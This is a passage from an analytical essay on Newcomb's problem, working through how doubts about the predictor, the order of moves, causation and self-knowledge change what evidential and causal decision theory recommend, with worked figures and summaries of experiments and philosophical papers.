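Since f₂ is at most 1 − c, the correlation can't be larger than the credence the agent has left over. With r = 0.99 and Nozick's payoffs, no correlation of this sort can make EDT recommend two-boxing if c is above about 0.506. Such a correlation therefore matters only to people who think there is probably no predictor.

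Even for them, the correlation needs an explanation. The agent's choice would have to share a cause with the organizer's decision to fill every box. For example, the organizer might fill all the boxes at promotional events, where it also serves champagne, and champagne might make people take whatever is on offer. But an agent who sees the champagne can take it into account before he chooses, and his choice then gives him little or no further evidence about the boxes. The correlation remains only if the cue affects him without his noticing it, and he would still need some reason to think that such a cue exists.

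A correlation in the other direction is at least as easy to imagine. People who suspect that the opaque box is empty have an obvious motive to two-box, since that guarantees them $1,000. If their suspicions are right slightly more often than chance, two-boxing is evidence that the box is always empty. This increases a − b, and it can make EDT recommend one-boxing even without a predictor. Suppose that c is zero and that the box is more likely by 0.01 to be always full if the agent one-boxes. Then a − b is 0.01, and EDT tells him to leave $1,000 behind because taking it would be bad news about the organizer. His choice resembles that of Nozick's man, who avoids an academic career because of what it would suggest about his father, and a causal decision theorist would object to both choices for the same reason.

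An agent who doesn't know which way the correlation runs has no reason to expect it to favor two-boxing. If he has a long record of players like himself, he doesn't need to know the direction. Any link between people's choices and the kind of game they were in has already affected how often one-boxers and two-boxers found the million, so his estimates of a and b include it.

### Credences without exact values

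So far the agent has had an exact value for c. Some philosophers think that thin evidence doesn't justify one. Borchert borrows an example from Elga in which a stranger on the street takes three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It seems absurd to insist on an exact credence that the next object will be more toothpaste. It may be no easier to settle on an exact credence that a stranger with two boxes is a genuine predictor. A long track record would help the agent estimate a and b, but the agent may be unsure whether the record is authentic.

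On this view, the agent's opinion is a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Suppose that his values for c run from 0.0001 to 0.1, that r is 0.99, and that the box is always empty if there is no predictor.

| Value of c | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | $99 | $1,001 |
| 0.1 | $99,000 | $2,000 |

Neither act is best on every value in the set. This happens whenever the set includes values on both sides of 0.00102, and EDT alone doesn't determine which act to choose in such cases.

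Borchert discusses several rules for such cases, though he applies them to CDT and to a different puzzle, the Frustrater. In that puzzle, the agent can take an envelope with $40 or one of two boxes that hold $100 between them, and a predictor tries to leave whichever box the agent takes empty. Under Levi's rule of E-admissibility, an option is permissible if it has the highest expected utility on at least one probability function in the agent's set. Applied to the evidential values in the table, this rule permits both one-boxing and two-boxing. Γ-maximin selects the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. The lowest value is $99 for one-boxing and $1,001 for two-boxing, so Γ-maximin selects two-boxing.

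An agent who follows Γ-maximin can therefore two-box even when most of the values of c he considers favor one-boxing. Whether he does depends on what he expects if there is no predictor. If he thinks the box would then always be full, the lowest expected value is $999,000 for one-boxing and $902,000 for two-boxing, so the rule selects one-boxing. His c could still be below the cutoff, but that possibility doesn't change his choice, because he would then expect about $1 million whichever he chose.

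The worst-case rule is also an addition to EDT, which only ranks the acts for one probability function at a time. Someone who used the midpoint of the range for c, about 0.05, would one-box, and so would someone who judged each act by its best case. They have the same evidence and doubts as someone who uses the worst-case rule, but they disagree because they are less cautious about doubts they can't measure.

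The worst-case rule's caution has a drawback. If the agent can't rule out a c of zero with an always-empty box, he must two-box under this rule even when the transparent box holds only one cent, and even if c is 0.9 or higher in most of his set. Borchert also acknowledges that an agent following Γ-maximin seems to be required to refuse new information in some cases, which many people would count against the rule.

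### Doubting what the problem stipulates

Nozick stipulates that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor, so someone who doubts the predictor may not be answering his question. William Berry, a reader, called John Q's solution "an unwarranted attempt to evade the strict terms of the problem". Another reader said that one can criticize a thought experiment as inconsistent or irrelevant, but can't answer it by calling it unrealistic. Neal also rules out doubt in his definition of a genuine Newcomb problem, which requires the participants to have such strong evidence about the setup and the predictor's accuracy that they ignore the possibility of being mistaken.

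The restriction is justified because the problem is meant to show which of two principles an agent should follow when they conflict. If he distrusts the predictor enough for EDT to recommend two-boxing, the principles agree and his choice doesn't favor either one. He might two-box for the same reason that a one-boxer with the same distrust would.

Defenders of doubt reply that people can't set aside what they know about the world just because they are told to. One reader of John Q's post thought a scam far more likely than such a predictor. He admitted that he might be arguing with the hypothetical, but said that gut instincts mean something only in a world that follows the rules they are adapted to. The forum post *Newcomb's problem, honesty, evidence, and hidden agendas* warns of manipulation, because a person who accepts the story too literally will respond predictably to anybody who claims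 to have foreseen his behavior. It therefore concentrates on testing whether the scientist in the story is honest and accurate.

A more philosophical version of this reply is to question whether anyone could rationally have the confidence that Nozick describes. Neal quotes Arif Ahmed, who says that even a version with a 90 percent accurate predictor is science fiction that no real person will face. He also quotes José Luis Bermúdez, who challenges people who take the problem seriously to explain how a rational agent could come to have the required conditional probabilities. The challenge gains support from Borchert's argument that if an agent's credences don't fit his evidence, a bad result for him is not a reason to reject the decision theory he followed. If no evidence could justify a large a − b, stipulating one would tell us little about which theory is right.

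Neal describes predictors that he thinks someone could build with statistical methods. They wouldn't be nearly perfect, but the evidential and causal recommendations conflict at any reliability above 0.5005. This low threshold also makes the doubters' objection less important. A doubter may reasonably care more about what EDT would recommend to him if someone really offered him the boxes than about what it recommends to an agent who trusts the predictor. But at Nozick's stakes and with utility linear in money, EDT recommends one-boxing in both cases unless his credence in a real predictor is below about one in a thousand or he takes one of the stranger hypotheses seriously.

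Most of the readers who wrote to *Scientific American* accepted the problem's terms. Gardner prints Nozick's count of the first 148 letters from people who tried to resolve the paradox.

| Response | Letters |
|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 89 |
| Take both boxes | 37 |
| Cheat in some way | 5 |
| The conditions are impossible or inconsistent | 13 |
| The predictor can't exist, because assuming that it does leads to a contradiction | 4 |

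Only 17 of the 148, about 11 percent, rejected the problem outright. People who thought it silly may not have bothered to write, so the true share was probably higher.

Some readers who called the conditions physically impossible pointed out that the predictor couldn't foresee every light signal that would reach the agent's eyes before he chose. George Fredericks, a physicist, argued that it would have to collect information faster than light. This is a reason to doubt a perfect predictor, but EDT only needs predictions slightly better than a coin toss, and the argument hardly rules those out. Other readers said that if decisions are almost certainly predictable, the agent has no free will and so makes no genuine choice. Nozick replied that predictability doesn't logically imply determinism, and that nobody has given a satisfactory account of free action. If the second objection were right,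 the agent would have nothing to decide, and a lower a − b wouldn't fix that.

Isaac Asimov treated his doubt as a reason to gamble. He would take both boxes, expecting to find the second one empty, as a gesture in favor of free will and against an omniscient God. Nozick was struck that no one used the same doubt to argue for one-boxing, on the grounds that a one-boxer either gets the million or proves the being fallible. Two of John Q's readers later made that argument, and one of them expected to earn more than the lost thousand by giving after-dinner speeches about it. An agent who values proving the predictor wrong at more than $1,000 has a reason to one-box even when his choice is no evidence about what is in the box. His reason and Asimov's both depend on payoffs that Nozick's table leaves out.

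### Experiments with a supposed predictor

Experiments can show how people behave when told that their choice has been foreseen, but it is hard to tell from the choice alone how much they believed. *Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992) suggests a reason for one-boxing that doesn't require calculation about the predictor. It argues that people who are uncertain often fail to think through each of the possibilities. Its main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing, whatever the other does. Many subjects competed when they knew what their opponent had done, whether the opponent had competed or cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know.

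This violates the sure-thing principle, due to the statistician Leonard Savage. Under this principle, if you would choose an act whether you learned that something was true or that it was false, you should also choose it without knowing which. Shafir and Tversky interpret choices in Newcomb's problem in the same way. A person might take both boxes if he knew that the million was there, and also if he knew that it wasn't, but take one box when he doesn't know.

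However, an agent who follows EDT would do the same. He leaves the extra thousand while he doesn't know what is in the opaque box, because his choice is evidence about it, and takes the thousand once he knows, because a then equals b. So the pattern could come from a failure to think through the possibilities or from careful evidential reasoning, and we would need to know what people believed about the predictor to tell which.

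Moderately good predictions are possible in a real experiment. In *Real-world implementation of Newcomb’s thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015) analyzed how participants moved a computer mouse during the explanation of the task and during the decision. This helped them predict the decision with 73 percent accuracy before the participant made it. If the predictions were equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, a − b would be 0.46, but we can't tell from the overall accuracy alone whether they were.

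The most detailed evidence about belief comes from Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*. They ran four online studies with 1,305 participants in total. In the first two, Box A held $1 and Box B held $3 or nothing. They told some participants that an AI system had predicted their choice and that the contents of Box B could no longer change. They told others that a random device had determined the contents. Nobody was told how accurate the AI was, and in fact no AI was making predictions. In the first study the program always "predicted" one-boxing, so a participant who suspected that Box B was always full would have been right.

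In that study, 41 of 100 participants one-boxed with the supposed AI and 26 of 100 with the random device. In the second study, some of the 601 participants first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot instructed to make them feel understood and predicted, and to finish by claiming to know what they would do next. After choosing, but before seeing the result, participants estimated how often in 100 new trials the AI or the random device would match their choice.

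| Second study | One-boxed | Average estimate of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no conversation | 45.0% | 62.1% |
| AI, after a conversation | 42.0% | 62.9% |
| Random device, no trial draws | 15.3% | 50.4% |
| Random device, after trial draws | 15.3% | 49.7% |

The participants evidently trusted the AI's predictions somewhat, and the conversation hardly changed how much. But the estimates don't explain who one-boxed, since Naito and Shirado found no significant difference between those of one-boxers and two-boxers. They suggest that one-boxing also depends on how strongly a person connects the choice he makes with the choice he expected to make.

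The average estimate wouldn't justify one-boxing under EDT either. With $1 and $3 in the boxes, S/L is one third, so the predictor has to be right more than two thirds of the time. If it is right 62 percent of the time for both choices, one-boxing is worth $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14. Some participants may have trusted the AI much more than the average, and for them one-boxing could have been the evidential choice. Each participant also gave an estimate only for the choice he had made. A one-boxer who answered 62 may have thought that the AI would forecast one-boxing 62 percent of the time whatever he did, in which case a equals b.

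About 15 percent of people gave up a dollar even when the contents of Box B had nothing to do with any prediction, although everyone had passed a comprehension check. We therefore can't count all of the one-boxers in the AI groups as believers. The difference between the groups, nearly 30 percentage points, is a better measure of the supposed prediction's effect.

These results also bear on a disagreement about modestly accurate predictors. According to Neal, Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right with a probability of only 0.6, but Neal thinks many people would take one. At Nozick's stakes, EDT would favor one-boxing, with an expected value of $600,000, over two-boxing, with $401,000. Naito and Shirado's participants put the AI's accuracy at about 0.6, and more than 40 percent of them one-boxed, even though the stakes were much less favorable to one-boxing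 than Nozick's. This supports Neal's view, though the participants had come up with the accuracy figure themselves and had only a few dollars to lose.

In the third study, 303 people read stories without real payoffs. In one story, a company has already decided whether to offer the reader a job, and the offer depends on a prediction that he won't interview elsewhere. The reader must decide whether to accept an interview with another company. Across all the stories, 10.6 percent chose the equivalent of one-boxing when there was no predictor, 26.7 percent when an AI made the prediction and 36.6 percent when a human expert did.

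In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction after each one. The program always predicted one-boxing for half of them and two-boxing for the other half. In the group for which it always predicted two-boxing, one-boxing became less common, but 30.6 percent still one-boxed in the last round. By then they had seen the program predict two-boxing four times in a row, which was good evidence that the opaque box would be empty again and that one-boxing would win them nothing.

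## Doubt about the rules and about what causes what

An agent can trust the predictor's accuracy and still doubt the stated account of how the game works. He may expect the opaque box to match his choice as often as it has in the past, but suspect that a trick is responsible, or that the predictor hasn't moved yet. Under EDT, these doubts matter only if they change a or b. They matter more under CDT, because some of them imply that his choice affects what is in the box.

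### Mackie's explanations of the accuracy

Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, cut the large sum to $10,000 because he found it hard to say whether a million dollars would be a blessing or a curse. This makes S/L 0.1, so EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* describes the explanations he considered for the predictor's success and the choice he thought reasonable under each.

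| What explains the accuracy | Mackie's choice | EDT's choice |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden trapdoor removes the money if the agent goes for the transparent box | One box | One box |
| The choice affects the past | One box | One box |
| The game repeats, and the predictor learns from each round | One box | One box, while rounds remain |
| The predictor reads a character that the agent can shape beforehand | Become a one-boxer | Become a one-boxer |
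| The predictor reads character, but people can systematically fool it | Look like a one-boxer, then take both | Both, if he is confident enough of fooling it |
| A hypnotist makes every player's choice match the box | No free choice | No free choice |
| Sheer luck | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Hypnosis that a few players can break | Both boxes | One box, unless he is nearly sure he has broken it |
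| Good psychology that a few players can fool | Both boxes | One box |

Nobody disputes the trapdoor case, where two-boxing makes the money disappear. Mackie disagrees with EDT when the choice is good evidence about the box's contents but has no influence on them.

Suppose the hypnotist's control sometimes fails. He fills half of the boxes and makes 95 percent of the players choose to match. The other 5 percent break free and are equally likely to choose either way. Then a is 0.975 and b is 0.025. Mackie thinks it is reasonable to take both boxes, but much harder when there is money in the opaque one. For an agent who follows EDT, that difficulty is a reason not to try, because succeeding would suggest that the box was empty. If x is the agent's credence that he has broken free, a − b is 1 − x. Under EDT, he should two-box only if x is above 0.9 at Mackie's stakes, or above 0.999 at Nozick's.

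The fallible psychologist is closest to what Nozick had in mind. In this case, the agent's character causes both the prediction and the choice. Mackie treats this case like luck because he thinks whatever made the predictor accurate in the past has no causal connection with the player's present move. For EDT, the two cases are very different. Luck gives no reason to expect another success, so an agent who attributes the record to luck doesn't trust the predictor's accuracy. A psychologist whom one player in a hundred can fool will probably be right again, and a − b is 0.98.

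Mackie's advice on fooling the predictor is that the best character to have, if it were possible, would be that of someone who seems certain to take only the closed box but changes his mind at the last minute. In a repeated game, he would have to appear reformed before each round and then yield to temptation again. An agent who follows EDT could do this too, but only if he expected it to work. If a is 0.95, he must assign a probability above 0.85 at Mackie's stakes, and above 0.949 at Nozick's, to finding the box full when he two-boxes. In Mackie's story the predictor has been right about everyone so far, which suggests that nobody has yet managed it.

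The encyclopedia article also describes Simon Burgess's view, which divides the problem into two periods, before and after the predictor finishes gathering information. In the first period, the agent should commit himself to one-boxing. If he reaches the second without having done so, he should take both boxes, though he will almost certainly find the opaque one empty. EDT gives the same advice for the first period, but in the second it still recommends one-boxing, because the uncommitted agent doesn't know the prediction and his choice is evidence about it. The exception is an agent who knows enough about himself to work out the prediction.

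Mackie concluded that the paradoxical situation, as people intend it, "simply cannot occur", a line that *against newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) uses as an epigraph. Mackie's survey doesn't seem to establish this. If the predictor is a psychologist who is usually right, the agent is free to choose and can't influence what is in the box, but has strong evidence about it. The evidential and causal recommendations conflict in this case, and nothing about the case is impossible.

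An agent who can't decide among the explanations can average a − b across them. Suppose he gives 40 percent probability to a psychologist of reliability 0.95, 30 percent to a trapdoor, 20 percent to the hypnotist who controls 95 percent of players, and 10 percent to luck. His a − b is then 0.36 + 0.30 + 0.19 + 0 = 0.85. EDT clearly recommends one-boxing, even though he doesn't know which explanation is true.

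### When the order of moves is unknown

The agent might also doubt that the predictor has already moved. Let h be his probability that it waits, watches him choose and only then fills the box or leaves it empty. A predictor that watches makes no mistakes, so in that case a − b is 1. If it moves first with reliability r, a − b is 2r − 1. Averaging the two gives

a − b = (1 − h)(2r − 1) + h.

This is larger than 2r − 1 whenever h is above zero and the predictor is fallible. If r is 0.6, for example, a 50 percent chance that the predictor waits raises a − b from 0.2 to 0.6. If a predictor that moves first can only guess, a − b equals h, and EDT still recommends one-boxing when h is above 0.001.

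The formula assumes that the agent's choice is no evidence about the order of moves. Suppose instead that the predictor waits with probability h₁ if the agent one-boxes and h₂ if the agent two-boxes. Then a = h₁ + (1 − h₁)r, which is at least r, and b = (1 − h₂)(1 − r), which is at most 1 − r. So a − b is at least 2r − 1, and doubt about the order never turns an evidential one-boxer into a two-boxer.

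The same doubt can change what CDT recommends. Let k be the agent's credence that his choice itself fixes the contents of the box, whether because the predictor is waiting, because there is a trapdoor, or for some other reason. Let p now be his probability that the box is full whatever he does. By Lewis's formula for CDT, one-boxing is then worth pL + kL, and two-boxing is worth pL + S, so CDT recommends one-boxing when

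kL > S.

With Nozick's sums, k only has to be above 0.001.

| Credence k that the choice fixes the contents | One-boxing's advantage under CDT |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.0005 | −$500 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.01 | $9,000 |
| 0.1 | $99,000 |

A causal decision theorist who is 99 percent sure of the official account should therefore one-box. An agent who follows EDT doesn't need an opinion about k. If a is 0.95 and b is 0.05, he one-boxes whether his choice causes the million to be there or only indicates that it is.

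### The Meta-Newcomb problem

In *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, Bostrom (2001) describes a case in which the agent's opinion about k depends on what he expects to do. The predictor either has already moved or will move after seeing the agent's choice, and in such games it moves first about half of the time. A Metapredictor has an excellent record of predicting both the predictor's choices and the agent's. It tells the agent that either he will take both boxes and the predictor will move after him, or he will take one box and the predictor has already moved.

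Bostrom points out that each preliminary decision a causal decision theorist makes here undermines itself. If he expects to take both boxes, he should believe that the predictor is waiting for his choice, which will determine what is in the opaque box, so he ought to take only that one. If he expects to take only the opaque box, he should believe that the predictor has already moved and that his choice can't affect what is in it, so he ought to take both.

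Bostrom gives no figures, but the result depends on them. Let m be the probability that the Metapredictor's statement is true given either choice. If the agent is certain that he will one-box, k is 1 − m. If m is 0.99, k is 0.01, which is ten times the value CDT needs to recommend one-boxing. If he expects to two-box, k is even higher. With this m, CDT therefore recommends one-boxing whichever choice he expects to make, so he can settle on it.

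The circle appears only when m is above 0.999. If m is 0.9999, a causal agent who is sure he will one-box has a reason to two-box, and one who is sure he will two-box has a reason to one-box. The two acts are equally good by the causal rule when his probability of two-boxing is about 0.0009. A causal theorist might say that deliberation should end at that probability, which would leave the agent almost certain to one-box. At Mackie's stakes, the circle appears with any m above 0.9.

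For EDT, the calculation is short. If the agent one-boxes, there is a probability of 1 − m that the predictor is still waiting and will fill the box, and a probability of m that it has already moved and was right with probability r. So

a = (1 − m) + mr.

If he two-boxes, he finds the million only if the predictor moved first and was wrong, so

b = (1 − m)(1 − r).

Subtracting gives a − b = r, whatever the value of m.

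Suppose r is 0.9. Without the Metapredictor's statement, the predictor is equally likely to move first or last, so one-boxing is worth $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000. With a Metapredictor who is right 90 percent of the time, one-boxing is worth $910,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The statement lowers the value of each act by $40,000, so the difference between them remains $899,000. In Bostrom's story, the non-causal decision theorist calls the problem a "piece of cake" and wins a million dollars.

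### What counts as influence

An agent who follows CDT also has to decide what counts as influencing the box. Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, tells a story set in a deterministic universe that obeys classical physics. The predictor is a collection of beings many orders of magnitude smaller than the player, who observe the particles in his body so precisely that they can calculate his choice. Schmidt argues that the player's choice influences whether they put the million in the box earlier.

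Another philosopher could accept every detail of the story and say that the earlier state of the particles is a common cause of the prediction and the choice. The first description makes k equal to 1 and the second makes it 0, so CDT recommends a different act under each. The beings are equally accurate under both descriptions, so EDT recommends the same act either way.

Leslie (1991) describes something in between. He imagines an exact double of himself in the other half of the universe, who is bound to throw a stone if Leslie throws one. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the double's throw. He doesn't think it is true causation, but he considers it just as good for making sure that something happens. If he wants a bird killed in the other half of the universe, he only has to throw a stone at the corresponding place in his own half.

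Price (2011), *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, closes the gap between the two decision theories altogether. Price proposes that one thing causally depends on another if an expert adviser, taking the agent's point of view, would treat doing the one as evidence for the other. On this account, if a and b still differ once the agent has considered everything he knows, the contents of the box depend causally on his choice, and CDT recommends one-boxing. Price accepts that people may keep a more traditional notion of cause, but he thinks they should then allow exceptions to CDT.

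He supports this with a case of foresight. A fair coin tossed at midnight will determine whether the opaque box holds a million dollars tomorrow. A reliable informant with a crystal ball tells the agent that the box will hold the million in 99 percent of future cases in which people one-box, and will be empty in 99 percent of those in which they two-box. Under EDT, this is equivalent to Newcomb's problem with a predictor of reliability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

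It is less clear what CDT should recommend. Price quotes Lewis as setting aside agents who think they have foreknowledge of chance events. Lewis had no firm views about these cases and thought them much more problematic for decision theory than Newcomb's problem. Yet he also held that someone with such foreknowledge should let it override the known chances when deciding what to believe. Price argues that it should guide choices in the same way. A two-boxer can reply that a person who one-boxes and wins would still have been $1,000 richer by taking both boxes. Price denies this, because on his account of causation that person would probably have found the opaque box empty if they had taken both. More facts about the predictor's accuracy will not settle this disagreement about what would have happened.

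Some people find it easier to believe in backward causation than to give up CDT. A columnist in the New Statesman (2025), in *Reviewing politics*, changed their mind about Newcomb's problem after considering Price's view that quantum mechanics requires, or at least permits, causes that work backward in time. At Nozick's stakes, a credence of 1 in 500 that his choice settles what the predictor did is enough for a causal decision theorist to take one box. But quantum mechanics alone doesn't justify that credence, since the past could depend on the future in some particle experiments without his choice affecting the predictor.

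### Whether anyone can believe the official account

James Joyce, another causal decision theorist whom Price quotes, makes it part of the definition of a Newcomb problem that the agent believes his act will not affect the prediction. But ordinary belief isn't enough for CDT to recommend two-boxing. Someone who is 99 percent sure he has no influence would normally say he believes it, but his k is 0.01.

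Dilip Ninan's *Illusions of Influence in Newcomb's Problem* (2006) suggests that we cannot fully believe the problem as stated. If he is right, some people drawn to one-boxing may be reasoning causally, while still suspecting that their choice affects what is in the box.

The low cutoff for k makes this plausible. It would also explain why a two-boxer would switch to one-boxing when the small sum is only $1, which EDT doesn't explain. At $1, CDT recommends one-boxing if k is above one in a million. So a causal reasoner with a k of one in 10,000, for example, should take both boxes when the transparent one holds $1,000 but only the opaque one when it holds $1. At $900,000, k would have to be above 0.9 to justify one-boxing, so nearly everyone who reasons this way should take both.

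Naito and Shirado's experiments are harder to explain this way. With $1 and $3 in the boxes, a causal reasoner would need a k above one third to one-box, yet more than 40 percent of participants one-boxed with the supposed AI. A faint suspicion of influence wouldn't justify one-boxing for those amounts, but it might still have swayed people who didn't calculate, so the results don't rule out Ninan's diagnosis.

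Some one-boxers accept the official story on reflection. Price quotes Terence Horgan, who recommends acting as if one's choice could influence the earlier prediction but says his argument doesn't presuppose backward causation. Ninan's diagnosis might explain why Horgan finds one-boxing attractive, but it doesn't refute his argument. It also gives an agent who follows EDT no reason to two-box. If such an agent became certain that his choice had no influence on the prediction, k would fall to zero, but the predictor's record would still be evidence about what is in his box.

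thiagovscoelho goes further and argues that it is irrational to believe that one is facing Newcomb's problem at all. On this view, which builds on Horgan's account, the problem requires the agent to know that he will probably act as predicted, without relying on any evidence about which act he will choose. But if he doesn't know both the prediction and the act, this knowledge must rest on some mechanism that links them. If the mechanism fixes his act whatever he concludes, he has nothing to decide. If his deliberation can still make a difference, thiagovscoelho argues, he can no longer know in advance that the act will match the prediction.

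The second half of this dilemma is weaker than the first. A person can be 90 percent confident that tomorrow's weather will match the forecast before learning anything about the forecast or the weather. The predictor was usually right about past players, who deliberated about the same payoffs, so an agent who knows this record has some evidence that it will be right about him too, even though deliberation might make people harder to predict than the weather. EDT requires only that a − b be above 0.001, not that he know the predictor will be right.

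### Wolpert and Benford's two games

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, turn the assumptions they attribute to one-boxers and two-boxers into two different games, and argue that Newcomb's problem doesn't specify which one the player faces. They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist.

In Fearful's game, the agent sets only the probability that he will one-box. If the predictor is perfect, he does best by making one-boxing certain, which earns him $1,000,000.

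In Realist's game, that probability must also be the same whichever prediction the predictor made. The agent then does best by taking both boxes, which earns him $1,000 plus $1,000,000 times the probability that the predictor predicted one-boxing.

Wolpert and Benford prove that these games are incompatible. Suppose the predictor is right 90 percent of the time for each kind of choice, and the agent is equally likely to make either.

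| | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor forecast one-boxing** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **Predictor forecast two-boxing** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The agent one-boxes 90 percent of the time when the predictor has forecast one-boxing, and 10 percent of the time when it has forecast two-boxing. Realist's game requires these figures to be equal, which is possible only if r² = (1 − r)², meaning r is 0.5, or if the agent is certain to choose one way. Wolpert and Benford note that if his choice is certain, he does better to one-box.

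This holds for any reliability above 0.5, so they call the stipulation of a perfect predictor a red herring and conclude that accuracy is irrelevant. They are right about the incompatibility, but accuracy still matters to Fearful's choice, because he should take both boxes if reliability is below 0.5005.

A more serious objection is that few causal decision theorists would accept Realist's reasoning as their own. Lewis recommends two-boxing however reliable the predictor is, so he isn't assuming that his choice is independent of the prediction. He grants that the two are correlated but denies that this is a reason to leave the thousand, so specifying the correlation would not change his mind.

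Wolpert and Benford also claim that their analysis would be the same if the "prediction" came after the choice, even if the predictor watched the agent choose. Realist would then have to assume that he could hide his choice completely, so that the predictor could only guess. EDT also gives the same recommendation for either order, provided that a and b stay the same. CDT doesn't, because the agent can influence what is in the box if the predictor fills it after watching the choice.

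An agent who follows EDT doesn't have to find out which game he is in. Let f be his credence that it is Fearful's. Realist's game affects a − b in the same way as a rigged box, because his choice is no evidence about the prediction there. So, if his choice is no evidence about which game he is in either,

a − b = f(2r − 1).

With a perfect predictor and Nozick's payoffs, he should two-box only if f is below 0.001, which means he must be more than 99.9 percent sure that he is in Realist's game. He can hardly be that sure if he trusts the predictor's accuracy, because in Realist's game the predictor could do no better than guess the more popular choice.

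In a footnote, Wolpert and Benford consider an agent who can choose which game to play. If the predictor in Fearful's game is perfect, he should choose Realist's game only if the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing there is above 0.999, because he would then expect more from taking both boxes than the $1,000,000 he would get by one-boxing in Fearful's. An agent who is unsure which game he is in doesn't need to know that probability, because two-boxing in Realist's game gains him $1,000 whatever the probability is.

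They also remark that, in the technical language of causal networks, the choice in Fearful's game "causally influences" the prediction. If a causal decision theorist takes this literally, his k equals f, and with a perfect predictor he should one-box whenever f is above 0.001, as EDT recommends.

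## What the agent knows about himself and the method of prediction

An agent can trust the predictor completely and still have an evidential reason to take both boxes, if he knows enough about himself and about how the predictor works. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box for everyone who has a certain gene and leaves it empty for everyone else, because 95 percent of carriers one-box and 95 percent of non-carriers two-box. An agent who has seen his own test result knows whether his opaque box is full. His choice gives him no further evidence about its contents, so a equals b and EDT recommends taking the extra $1,000.

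In this case, the test result screens off the act from the prediction, which means that once the agent knows the result, the act gives no further evidence about the prediction. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) gives a simpler example, in which the agent feels a tickle in his left little finger only when the million is in the box. Few people feel such a tickle, but in the early 1980s the philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that a rational agent always has something that screens off the act in the same way, so EDT recommends two-boxing after all. Their argument became known as the tickle defence.

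### Eells's argument

Huttegger and Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, both set out Eells's version. It has four premises:

- Something about the agent, such as the way his mind works, caused both the prediction and his choice.
- This common cause influences a rational agent's choice only by giving him beliefs and desires that make one act look best.
- It has no significant influence on the rule by which he chooses.
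- When he chooses, he knows what he believes and desires.

Let C be the common cause and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, which Eells called a metatickle. If C influences the choice only through T, someone whose beliefs and desires are T is equally likely to one-box with or without C:

P(one-box | T and C) = P(one-box | T and not C).

Independence is symmetric, so for an agent who knows T, one-boxing is no evidence of C. If the prediction is connected with the act only through C, one-boxing is no evidence about the prediction either, so a = b.

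The argument is easiest to follow in a medical case. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested in the 1950s that a gene might both incline people to smoke and give them lung cancer, so smoking would be only a sign of the disease. Jeffrey's *Decision* gives figures for a smoker who believes this and is 30 percent sure he has the bad form of the gene.

| | Bad form | Good form |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of continuing to smoke | 0.9 | 0.5 |
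| Probability of cancer | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The smoker's probability of cancer is then about 0.093 if he continues and 0.025 if he quits. With Jeffrey's utilities, quitting is better by 1.8 units. But if the smoker learned which form he had, continuing would be better, by 4.2 units with the bad form and 4.96 with the good one. Eells argues that the smoker doesn't need a genetic test, because he already knows how much he enjoys smoking. If the gene makes people smoke by making them enjoy it, his decision adds no further evidence about which form he has.

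### How much self-knowledge is enough

The tickle defence concludes that a and b are exactly equal. EDT can recommend two-boxing when they are only approximately equal, but at Nozick's stakes they have to be very close. Suppose the box is full with probability 0.99 for people with some trait and 0.01 for people without it. Let δ be the agent's probability that he has the trait given that he one-boxes, minus his probability that he has it given that he two-boxes. If the trait screens off the act, then

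a − b = 0.98δ,

and EDT recommends two-boxing only if δ is below about 0.00102.

The agent could get δ this low by becoming nearly certain about the trait. Suppose he thinks people with it one-box 95 percent of the time and people without it 5 percent of the time.

| Agent's credence that he has the trait | δ | One-boxing's advantage under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.900 | $881,000 |
| 90% | 0.673 | $658,000 |
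| 99% | 0.160 | $156,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.019 | $17,200 |
| 99.99% | 0.002 | $850 |

EDT recommends two-boxing only once the agent's credence reaches about 99.995 percent. If he started at even odds, a genetic test that is wrong once in 10,000 times wouldn't be accurate enough to bring him to that level.

Eells's agent only needs to know enough about his beliefs and desires that the trait makes no further difference to how likely he is to one-box. He doesn't need to know whether he has the trait. If he gives the trait and one-boxing a probability of 50% each, δ is his probability of one-boxing with the trait minus his probability of one-boxing without it. EDT recommends two-boxing only if these probabilities differ by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point. If they differ by one percentage point, one-boxing is worth $8,800 more than two-boxing.

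### Objections to the premises

Lewis objected to the premise about self-knowledge. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, he grants that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he says decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Such a person may not know how strong his beliefs and desires are until he acts, or something other than these may influence his choice.

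Huttegger replies that every decision theory is demanding and that we should compare the two theories at their best. CDT, for example, requires people to weigh all the relevant causal hypotheses. Following Robert Stalnaker, he adds that people may have access to beliefs they can't put into words. These replies are reasonable if we want to know which theory is better. But someone who wants to know what EDT recommends to him has to use his own a and b, and rough knowledge of his own mind won't make a and b nearly equal.

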